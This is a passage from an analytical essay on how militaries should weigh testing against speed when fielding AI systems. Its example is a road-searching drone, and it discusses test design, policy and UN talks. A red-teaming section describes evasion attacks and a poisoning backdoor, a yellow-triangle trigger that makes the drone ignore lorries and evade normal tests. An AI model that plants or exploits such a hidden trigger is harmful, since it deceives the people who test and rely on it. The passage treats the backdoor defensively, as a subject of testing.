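Suppose d is 0.7, and that L is 100 and C is 10 in whatever unit the commander uses for harm. If p is 0.2, the left side is 14, so it is better to test first. If p is 0.1, the left side is 7, so it is better to field the drone at once. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a serious defect is one in seven.

So it can be rational to skip a test, but only for someone with grounds for their estimates of p and L. A commander who puts p between 5 and 40 per cent gets an answer between 3.5 and 28, and cannot tell whether to test. For a learned model, the best grounds for p are usually earlier tests of the same model, or of a very similar one in similar conditions, so justifying a decision to skip one test usually requires results from another.

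The rule also slightly overstates the value of testing, because it assumes a good system always passes. Suppose the test wrongly fails a good drone one time in ten, and the brigade then goes without a drone worth 60 to it. When p is 0.2, that adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 60, or 4.8, to the expected loss from testing. The total is now 14.8, which is more than the 14 that testing saves, so testing is no longer worthwhile. An office that rejects good equipment does harm, even if nobody investigates it.

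But commanders rarely have to choose between a full test and none. A short test might cost 1 and find the defect only 30 per cent of the time. If we again ignore wrongful failures, this test is worth running even when p is 0.1, because it saves 3 on average. When p is 0.2, its net gain is 5, compared with 4 for the long test. The long test is better when more is at stake. If p is still 0.2 but L is 1,000, its net gain is 130, compared with 59 for the short test. An army could reasonably give twenty drones a quick check and send them to one company, then test much more thoroughly before it buys 20,000.

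When Hegseth wrote that the risks of slowness outweigh those of imperfect alignment, he was in effect claiming that C is larger than p × d × L across the whole department. That is probably true of some of its projects, but he gave no figures for any of them.

### Ten projects in October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of what project teams know in its report of 14 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance.

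Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment, according to NPR's account on KJZZ. This is partly good news, because those teams can warn commanders about the risks. The other four may have had low-risk or early-stage projects, or they may not have looked for risks.

Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four told GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out these six principles, which include verification and real-time monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets were signals from the department and not binding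 instructions. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

GAO also found that only three of the ten authorised posts in the department's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI remained incomplete in April. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes GAO's two recommendations as a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department accepted both but had carried out neither by 22 October.

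Ten projects out of 378 is a small sample, and GAO chose which ones to include. A project can also depart from the tenets and still have excellent test data. The survey therefore doesn't show that the department is fielding AI without evidence, but some teams could not answer a basic question about how anyone would notice a failure, and those teams would struggle to estimate p.

GAO also argues that care and speed are compatible, and that the department has to develop AI responsibly so that soldiers can adopt it "quickly and confidently". The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI made the same argument. Fast delivery gains nothing if soldiers leave a drone in its box because they do not trust it, so testing that earns their trust recovers part of C. This is plausible, but GAO offers it as a reason for the policy and does not measure the effect.

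Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, were more critical in a letter of 21 September. They were concerned that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

### A memo that counts delay as a risk

Hegseth's policy on drone defence is more careful than his AI strategy. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. It covers sensors, jammers and lasers, whether or not they use AI. The trade news site ExecutiveGov lists its main rules. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's work against small drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's office.

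Hegseth reissued the memo on 5 November with minor corrections, mostly about which lawyers handle reviews. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, had already used the phrase in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*: "I want to think about the risk of inaction."

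The memo corrects a bias. An official who approves a bad jammer may have to explain it to an inquiry, but one who delays a good jammer for a year usually faces no questions. Such an official will treat C as zero. The loss from each delay becomes harder to ignore once somebody has to write it down.

Hegseth did not treat the risk of fielding as zero either. Officials may give interim or time-limited approval "when testing supports low or manageable risk", according to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. The announcement adds that the memo "does not authorize violations of law or compromises to public or Service member safety". Someone therefore has to test the system first, at least briefly, and the operator gets it while the longer paperwork continues. This is close to the short test in the arithmetic above, and it counts as informed risk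 acceptance if the test results reach the approving official.

Some of the other rules are riskier. It is sensible to bar services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. But officials must also rely on existing clearances, including clearances of single components or test results, when another commander faces "the same threat". A jammer that worked safely at a desert base may face the same kind of drone beside an international airport, where the operating envelope is different and the jammer could disrupt the navigation of passing airliners.

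The paperwork also favors approval. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it up the chain, while ExecutiveGov lists no such duty for an official who approves. An official with a doubtful test report might well conclude that the risk is "manageable".

### Who bears the risk

The decision rule adds all the harm together, but the person who applies it may not suffer all of it. Suppose that a defect in the drone would do 100 units of harm, 40 to the brigade and 60 to civilians on the road. All the harm from delay falls on the brigade, because its soldiers have to search the road in the meantime. If p is 0.2 and the commander counts only the brigade's losses, testing prevents 5.6 units of expected harm while the delay causes 10, so the commander skips the test. A commander who also counts the civilians finds that testing prevents 14 units and, on the same evidence, decides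 to test.

Soldiers have at least agreed to serve under officers who can send them into danger, and those officers answer to the same army. Allies have less say. When an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003, the aircraft's crew had played no part in deciding how much to trust the Patriot's software. Civilians near the target have no say and may not know the system exists.

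*Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column by Walter Pincus in The Cipher Brief, describes a similar case in Texas in February 2026. Border officers borrowed a 20-kilowatt laser from the Pentagon and fired it from Fort Bliss, an army base at El Paso, at what they took to be a drug cartel's drones, but they shot down metallic party balloons. Nobody had coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. No account attributes the mistake to a learned model. But a worse mistake would have harmed airline passengers, who were in no position to accept or refuse the risk.

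A later agreement partly fills that gap. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) describes a memorandum that the Pentagon and four other departments signed in November. Under it, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks the precautions fall short. The FAA is independent of the commander who wants the laser, and its job is to protect the people in the aircraft. The departments have not published the text, so outsiders cannot check how much power the FAA has in practice. Civilians on a foreign road have no comparable agency, so they depend on the laws of war and on whether someone has checked the weapon against those laws.

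Delay can also harm civilians. If a slow approval leaves a stadium without protection from an explosive drone, the spectators have not consented to that risk either. A decision-maker who counts the risk to civilians from fielding an untested system also has to count the risk to them from delaying it.

### Refusing what nobody can test

Some critics of rapid fielding think armies should not use a weapon that nobody can adequately test. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds a version of this view. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest.

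Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The road-searching drone does not meet this definition as long as an operator decides when to fire, but it would if the brigade armed it and let it attack whatever it flagged.

The scope of the ban depends on how strictly governments read "unpredictable". If a weapon is unpredictable whenever nobody knows how it will behave in some untested situation, the ban covers every weapon with a learned model and a lot of ordinary software as well. The ban is much narrower if a weapon is unpredictable only when nobody can set useful limits on its effects where an army intends to use it. This reading fits the ICRC's word "sufficiently" better, and it makes the ban depend on testing, because someone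 must measure a weapon's effects before anyone can say whether the ban covers it.

Existing law creates the same need. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy, and the waiver for urgent need in Directive 3000.09 does not cover that review.

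Among other things, the reviewer has to decide whether the weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that soldiers cannot direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. For a rifle, the reviewer can look at accuracy and ammunition, because the soldier chooses the target. In an armed version of the drone, the classifier helps choose the target, so the reviewer needs the same facts about the classifier's errors as a commander does, and a lawyer cannot work those out from a description of the weapon.

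The treaty sets no maximum error rate, so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same figures. One might approve the drone for open desert and forbid it in towns. But without figures the reviewer can only guess or refuse. Hegseth's counter-drone memo generally allows ten days for a legal review, counted from the day the reviewer has the necessary information. That may be plenty of time for a lawyer with a good test report, but the count should not start until the lawyer has one.

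A review also depends on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that such judgment "requires robustly understanding a system's operating boundaries" through development, testing and training. An operator who does not know when the drone is likely to be wrong can't do much to judge its targets before approving them.

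Developers could once refuse as well, by writing limits into their terms of use. In his January strategy, Hegseth largely removed that option by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable for targeting can still say so or decline the contract, but it will find it harder to sell the model while forbidding that use.

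### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The definition had been one of the main points of dispute. In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

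The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 November and argued until the early hours of 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions.

The parties agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Some observers and former military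 officials now want governments to prepare for a separate process outside the convention, where no single state could block a treaty, though states that dislike the treaty could stay out of it.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Few countries have a stronger wartime reason to field drones quickly. Ukraine's position suggests that a government can want both fast fielding and legal limits, although nobody yet knows what those limits would be.

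### What refusal costs

A brigade that refuses the drone still has to deal with the road. It might shell a crossroads based on an hour-old report, a method whose false-alarm rate nobody will have measured. Human analysts were wrong about one object in six in the Pentagon's data on Maven. If a tested drone would make fewer mistakes than the alternative, refusing it could kill more civilians. The enemy may also field AI weapons even if the brigade does not. North Korea, one of the five states that voted no, boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo shortly before the Geneva meeting.

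The decision rule can include refusal as a third option, with a value of zero. If a working drone is still worth 60, p is still 0.2, the test still costs 10 and good drones still always pass, then fielding the drone untested is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × L. Testing it first, and fielding it only if it passes, is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × L − 10.

| Loss from a defect (L) | Chance that the test finds it (d) | Field untested | Test first | Refuse |
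|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 28 | 32 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −152 | −22 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −152 | 28 | 0 |

When a defect would do limited harm, refusal is the worst choice, worse even than fielding the drone untested. In the second row, a defect would be ten times as harmful and the test misses three defects in ten, so the ICRC's answer is correct and the brigade should not use the drone. In the third row, the harm is just as great, but a better test makes the drone worth using. With these numbers, using it becomes the better choice once the test can find about 81 per cent of serious defects.

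A supporter of the ICRC could rightly object that the laws of war limit where anyone may use the table. An indiscriminate weapon is illegal even if its benefits outweigh its harms, and a commander may not treat the lives of a family on the road as interchangeable with a faster advance. But a reviewer still needs evidence to decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate, and the commander still has to choose among lawful weapons.

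The table also makes it harder to refuse on principle without looking at the tests. Someone who says that nobody can adequately test the drone is claiming that d is low for the defects that matter. That may be true of only some weapons, and L varies too. Neither Hegseth's general rule in favour of speed nor a general rule of refusal involves this comparison.

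## What a limited set of tests can show

In that table, the right decision about the drone depended on how many serious defects a test could find. Testers with a few weeks and a few thousand trials can find more defects mainly by choosing the trials well. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an IDA study, that testers of any system have to identify its tasks, outcomes they can measure, conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that let them draw conclusions about the conditions in between. In their view, AI doesn't change these steps but makes the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective.

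Suppose an army test team now has to evaluate the road-searching drone. (The drone's results below are invented, but the methods and the arithmetic are standard.)

### The mission and the operating envelope

The team starts by writing down what the drone is for. "Find enemy vehicles" is too vague for any test result to contradict. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), officials complain that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. A testable version might be: "Search open roads between dawn and dusk, at 100 to 200 metres, in dry weather or rain but above freezing, and mark military vehicles for an operator who decides whether to fire."

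A narrower envelope needs fewer tests, but the brigade can use the drone on fewer days. Soldiers must also be able to tell when they have left the envelope. They can read a thermometer, but they can't tell whether a road resembles the developer's training images. The drone is unlikely to warn them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) explains that AI models cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar data. A model trained without images from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold but will still produce answers.

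Someone also has to tell the testers that the system contains a learned model, and this does not happen automatically. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None replied, although the center itself counted several hundred that involved AI.

### Choosing what to measure

In Manual 5000.101, its rules for operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense tells testers to report accuracy, precision and recall. For the drone, accuracy is the share of all vehicles it classifies correctly, precision is the share of the vehicles it marks that are military, and recall is the share of military vehicles it marks. On the earlier road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, the drone had 95 per cent accuracy, 28 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall.

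A broken drone that never marked anything would be 98 per cent accurate on the same road, because 980 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian. The team therefore sets separate limits for missed targets and false alarms before the first flight, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. For example, the brigade might accept a drone that flags no more than 10 per cent of civilian vehicles.

### Varying several conditions at once

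A factor is a condition that testers vary, and a level is one of its settings. A designed experiment changes several factors together, rather than one at a time, according to a plan that lets the testers separate their effects afterwards. The team might take two factors, weather and altitude, at two levels each, and fly the drone over 100 civilian vehicles in each of the four combinations.

| Civilian vehicles flagged | At 100 metres | At 200 metres |
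|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Rain | 8 per cent | 22 per cent |

The average is 5 per cent in dry weather and 15 per cent in rain, so rain adds 10 percentage points. The average is 6 per cent at 100 metres and 14 per cent at 200 metres, so the higher altitude adds 8 points. Both estimates use all 400 vehicles.

A team that changed one factor at a time would have flown low in dry weather, low in rain and high in dry weather. Rain would have seemed to add 4 points and altitude 2, so the team would have predicted 10 per cent for high flights in rain. The real figure is 22 per cent, because rain raises it more at high altitude, where each vehicle fills fewer pixels, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

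The results are also uncertain. With 95 per cent confidence, the effect of rain is 10 points, give or take about 6, so the team can be fairly sure that rain matters. The drop from flying higher is 12 points larger in rain than in dry weather, give or take about 11, so the team should fly more tests in the rain before it concludes much about this difference.

Ten factors at two levels each give 1,024 combinations, but testers rarely need to run them all. A standard plan with 32 combinations can estimate all ten individual effects without confusing them with interactions between pairs. A plan with 128 can also estimate the interaction of each pair separately. With either plan, the team has to assume that interactions among three or more factors are small. Because each factor is tested at only two levels, the team also has to assume that nothing unexpected happens between those levels, which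 is a safer assumption for averages than for single vehicles.

### Covering every pair

Designed experiments measure how much each factor matters on average. An average would hide a single bad combination, such as a steep camera angle with a low sun. A test team worried about such combinations can use a covering array, which includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once.

Ten factors at five levels form 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of levels, so the tests must cover 1,125 pairs of levels. One run covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least 25 runs. Exactly 25 isn't enough, because a 25-run plan that covers each pair of levels once can include at most six five-level factors. The smallest arrays in published tables for ten factors have about 36 runs. If each run takes the drone past 40 civilian vehicles, the team can finish in four days, whereas testing every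 combination would take more than 18 years.

In its manual, the Department of Defense calls this family of methods "pseudo-exhaustive testing". The tests can miss faults that appear only when three factors coincide, for instance when rain, low sun and a steep camera angle together turn a bus roof into glare. Ten factors with five levels each produce 15,000 three-way combinations, and 36 runs can include at most 29 per cent of them. Covering them all would take at least 125 runs, which could still miss faults that need four factors.

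Ordinary software given the same input usually fails every time or never, so one run per combination is enough, but a learned classifier makes some errors under every combination. If the drone normally flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, the team should expect two false alarms in a run with 40 of them, and about five of the 36 runs will have four or more by chance. A combination that raises the rate to 25 per cent will stand out, with about ten false alarms. One that doubles the rate probably won't, so the team has to fly the suspicious combinations again.

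Somebody also has to decide the right answer for every vehicle. Differential testing, another technique in the manual, can reduce that work. The team gives the same footage to two similar classifiers and looks closely only where they disagree. This misses mistakes that both classifiers make, which may be common if the developers trained them on similar pictures.

The choice of test pictures matters because a drone's success on 5,000 pictures of the same dry road shows little about how it would perform elsewhere. Under the manual, developers and testers share one test set so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers must also have an independent set that contains nothing from the other sets and that the developers never see. It should mix familiar and unfamiliar scenes and include some erroneous inputs. The manual also suggests that testers measure how much the test data differs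 from the training data and check whether it contains the combinations of features that soldiers will meet.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulated flights cost little and harm nobody, so the team can run thousands of them and concentrate on scenes where the drone is likely to fail. In an adaptive search, the team begins with a few hundred random scenes and records, for each school bus, how close the classifier came to calling it a troop carrier. A program uses those scores to estimate roughly where the drone is weakest. It then tries new scenes where it predicts failures or has little data, and updates its estimate after each batch. Scores let the program find weaknesses before the drone has failed in any scene, which pass-or-fail results would not.

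Suppose the search finds that low sun on a wet road makes the drone misread buses, and that the brigade will meet this glare in 1 of every 1,000 bus sightings. The team then simulates 2,000 sightings, half of them in glare. The drone fails 100 times in glare and never fails without it. Reporting a failure rate of 5 per cent would be wrong, because the team deliberately simulated glare far more often than it occurs.

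Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Each run gets a weight w, the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test. For glare, w is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. For everything else it is 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs:

(100 × 0.002) / 2,000 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of sightings would have needed about a million runs to estimate it as precisely.

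The saving depends on the search having found all the important failures. If the drone had also failed in just one of the 1,000 ordinary runs, that failure would have carried a weight of 1.998 and raised the estimate to about 1 in 900. Even 1,000 runs without a failure cannot rule out such failures, since by the zero-failure formula they only exclude a rate above roughly 3 in 1,000. The team also had to assume how often glare occurs, and that assumption could be too low if an enemy learns about the weakness and times a convoy for sunset.

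### Checking the simulator against live flight

All these numbers describe a drone in a simulator. To find out whether they also describe the real one, the team flies some of the same conditions live and compares the results. The live flights should include conditions where the simulator predicts success as well as some where the search found failures. If the team recreates ten of those failure conditions and the real drone fails in only two, the search has mostly found faults in the simulator.

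Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will flag 6 per cent of civilian vehicles at dusk. In live dusk flights covering 400 civilian vehicles, the drone flags 44 instead of the expected 24. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the team cannot rely on the simulator at dusk. The team could adjust the simulator to predict 11 per cent, but would then need new flights to check the adjustment, because a simulator adjusted to fit the first flights will match them even if its predictions for other flights are wrong.

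Averages can also mislead, because a simulator that underestimates performance on dry days and overestimates it in rain may still match the live results overall.

The best-known example of a gap between simulation and flight comes from fighter aircraft. In 2020 an AI agent beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights organised by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA and the Air Force later flew such agents in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who can switch the AI off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that the agent stopped performing as it had in the simulator. Josh Wallin of CNAS described this at the 9 April launch of his report on military AI testing (CNAS, *Virtual Event*, 2025). He said that many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited people in simulation were reasons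 for test pilots to "shut off the autonomy".

He did not say which flights he meant, but DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, reported that the safety pilots never needed to switch the AI off during the 2023 dogfights. Both accounts could be true if the pilots switched the agents off in earlier flights and engineers then changed them. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, describes the same cycle, with test pilots telling engineers after each flight whether they could anticipate and understand what the agent did. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and only later went nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour. This explanation is still a guess, though, and Wallin's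 story is second-hand.

If he is right, even a perfect simulation of the aircraft's movements might have missed the problem, because nobody was scoring whether a person on board would tolerate them. The pilots seem to have objected to the same behaviours that had won simulated fights. In his CNAS report, Wallin similarly warns that new tactics from machine learning can hold back adoption if developers ignore the concerns of testers and operators. He also wants test safety rules to reflect the lower risk to life when nobody is on board. With an uncrewed aircraft, testers could sometimes let a strange manoeuvre continue to see how it ends.

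Strange manoeuvres can also be mistakes. In autumn 2025 Major Greg Search was standing by to take control during the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of the Air Force's new uncrewed wingmen. The software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot could do. It made an inappropriate turn, so he ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) nonetheless argues that operators should judge surprising behaviour on its merits, since the Air Force is paying for improvisation. That may be right in combat. In a test, somebody has to decide beforehand what would count as a good surprise, because otherwise any odd turn could be judged brilliant.

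*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes more successful flights, made by the X-62A in September 2024 with a safety filter, a form of runtime assurance, that overrode the pilot near set limits. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the result applies to the filter and not to an AI pilot. If the 14 points had been random trials, passing them all would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 19 per cent. They were not random, and withstanding deliberate attempts to defeat the filter is stronger evidence than that, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

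Lockheed Martin has also flown an AI agent on the X-62A in missile-evasion trials with more than 100 test points, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. Engineers first calibrated an F-16 simulator to the aircraft's modified aerodynamics and checked that the agent behaved the same way on the flight hardware.

These flights covered a small part of air combat. An Air Force test pilot writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air. An agent has an easier task when it knows exactly where its opponent is than when it must find the opponent with a jammed radar.

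### Attacking the drone

The enemy will try to defeat the road-searching drone from its first day at the front, so the team hires a red team to try beforehand. The red team hangs nets over lorries, parks decoys in fields and paints patterns on roofs. It also tries to break into the drone's software, because the National Academies warn that ordinary cyber weaknesses often matter more than attacks designed specifically for AI.

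Manual 5000.101 requires tests against several such attacks. Evasion means fooling the model with a misleading input, as the nets do. Data poisoning means tampering with the training data. Attackers may also query a model repeatedly or extract information from it, perhaps by trying patterns on a captured drone until they find one it ignores.

Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is especially hard to find. Suppose an enemy slips pictures into the training data that teach the drone to ignore any lorry with a small yellow triangle on its door. The drone will behave normally in every test without a yellow triangle. The National Academies committee calls it "intractable" to test every possible trigger, and suggests protecting the data and fitting a monitor to detect falling performance in use. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the monitor catches it, but a real enemy may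 choose a subtler trigger than the testers did.

If a red team hides nine lorries out of ten from a drone, that result depends on the team's skill and time as well as the drone's weakness, so it isn't the drone's failure rate. Likewise, a red team that finds nothing may not have tried hard. Testers should therefore report how many people attacked the drone, for how long and with what access. Porter and colleagues also suggest comparing how quickly an enemy can find new tricks with how quickly the developer can counter them. If the red team needs five days to find a new trick and the developer needs thirty to fix it, the drone will spend most of the war with a known weakness.

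### Giving it to tired soldiers

So far the team has mostly tested a classifier. The brigade will use a drone with an operator, and the two together may perform much better or worse than the classifier alone.

On the road with 1,000 vehicles, the operator sees 68 marked vehicles, 19 military and 49 civilian. A fresh operator who accepts 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 10 per cent of the civilian ones ends up with about 22 vehicles, 77 per cent of them military. An exhausted operator using the same software, who still accepts 90 per cent of the military vehicles but also accepts 30 per cent of the civilian ones, ends up with about 32, nearly half of them civilian.

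Testers can measure this by giving real platoons the drone on some days and only its plain video on others, in random order, and comparing the soldiers' decisions. The plain-video days are needed to tell whether the marks help. Some trials should also take the drone outside its expected operating conditions without warning. Under the manual, testers must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do in those conditions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also check the instructions given to the soldiers.

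The test plan should also cover operator workload. *Search* argues that an operator's spare attention is part of an agent's input, because a pilot racing to intercept an enemy may manage one command every five minutes. The drone's operators may be driving or under fire, so a test in a quiet tent would overstate how well they perform.

Some capabilities are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. For these, Porter and colleagues recommend treating the system like a junior doctor. The army fields the least risky function first, under supervision, and has the system record what it would have done with more authority. If somebody proposed arming the drone, it could first spend months taking pictures and recording which vehicles it would have attacked. That evidence would come from real roads and enemies, although the enemy might behave differently once the drone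 could shoot.

### What the Pentagon requires, and what it only advises

The Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101 in December 2024, and it still appears to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026, lists it with no changes. The list also includes a companion manual on validating simulations.

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems and the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems are only advice. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that instructions and manuals set out "WHAT is required", while guidebooks sit below them and supply detail. The September guidebook states that it "is not a directive". DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, still lists the February guidebook and records no withdrawal. The Office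 of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment says on an undated page that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is "not yet available" and points readers to the guidebook in the meantime. So a programme that ignored adaptive search during development would go against advice but would not break an AI-specific rule. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) concluded more broadly that the department needs to update its testing policies to support modernisation.

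The manual fits the road-searching drone well because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers. It explicitly excludes generative AI, including agents built on language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequences of choices succeed, as Lockheed's missile-evasion agent did. The Department of Defense also leaves a fuller treatment of both to future editions of its February guidebook. The September guidebook covers autonomous machines that act physically but omits decision aids that do not. The Pentagon's most detailed binding procedures therefore cover the kind of AI that testers understand best and exclude some of its most ambitious projects.

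### Reporting what the tests covered

Under the manual, testers must define the operational space and explain how their evidence supports conclusions about all of it. After more flights, the report on the drone might centre on a table like this one.

| Conditions | Civilian vehicles in live trials | Share flagged | 95 per cent range | Within the 10 per cent limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 800 | 5 per cent | 4 to 7 | Yes |
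| Daylight, rain, 100 metres | 400 | 8 per cent | 6 to 11 | Not shown |
| Daylight, rain, 200 metres | 400 | 22 per cent | 18 to 26 | No |
| Dusk, dry | 400 | 11 per cent | 8 to 14 | Not shown |
| Fog, snow or towns | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

The drone may well meet the limit in low flights through rain, even though the result there is "not shown", and testing it on another few hundred vehicles could settle the question. A general short of time could reasonably allow low flights in rain and forbid high ones, but could not make that choice from an overall score. The ranges also assume that the test vehicles resemble those the brigade will meet, and they apply only to the software version that the team flew.

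The report would add the matching figures for missed targets, the results of the operator trials, and a list of the tricks that beat the drone. It would present simulated and live results separately and show where they differed. If the drone also made 300 separate live passes over school buses without marking one as a troop carrier, the report could put that error rate below 1 in 100 for the conditions of those passes. It would need to warn that the simulator's figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the simulator, the guess about glare, and the search having missed nothing.

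The team can claim from this evidence that this version of the drone flags about 5 per cent of civilian vehicles on dry, open roads in daylight at 100 to 200 metres, and that the true figure is probably between 4 and 7 per cent. The tests do not show that the drone is safe in fog, in a town, or against an enemy who has found a trick that the red team missed. A brigade that takes the drone into the mountains in winter will be using it in untested conditions.

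## What independence adds, and what it costs

The army team that tested the road-searching drone had to make dozens of small decisions, including which roads to fly over, when to discard a flight because the camera had jammed, and when to stop. A tester who wanted the drone to pass could make each decision slightly in its favor, and nobody reading the report would notice. The fourth premise is that test evidence is credible only if someone independent produces or checks it.

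### Kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Evaluators have technical independence if they did not help build the system and work out for themselves what could go wrong. They have managerial independence if they choose what to test and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission. They have financial independence if the developer does not control their budget, and so cannot stop an awkward test by withdrawing the money.

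For AI, the evaluator's reporting line and access to the system, its data and its logs matter at least as much. A finding that goes only to the programme manager may never reach anyone else. An evaluator who cannot see the training images, for instance, cannot check whether the test images were among them.

A test body can be independent in some ways and not in others. Under the statute reproduced by PolicyRisk, the director of the Pentagon test office can give the Secretary an opinion without the "approval or concurrence" of any other official. The director and staff are also independent of the under secretaries for acquisition and for research and engineering. But the Secretary, whose January 2026 strategy rewards speed, largely decides the office's budget and staffing.

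| | Did not build the system | Chooses its own tests | Budget safe from the programme | Reports outside the programme | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Yes | Approves test plans for major programmes | Yes, but the Secretary can cut it | Yes | The department's own records, by law |
| Test team inside the programme office | Usually | Partly | No | Rarely | Usually good |
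| Developer's quality department | Partly | Partly | No | No | Nearly complete |

The people with the best access to a system tend to have the least freedom to report what they find. An outside laboratory hired by the developer has a different mix of access and freedom, because it did not build the drone but wants to be hired again.

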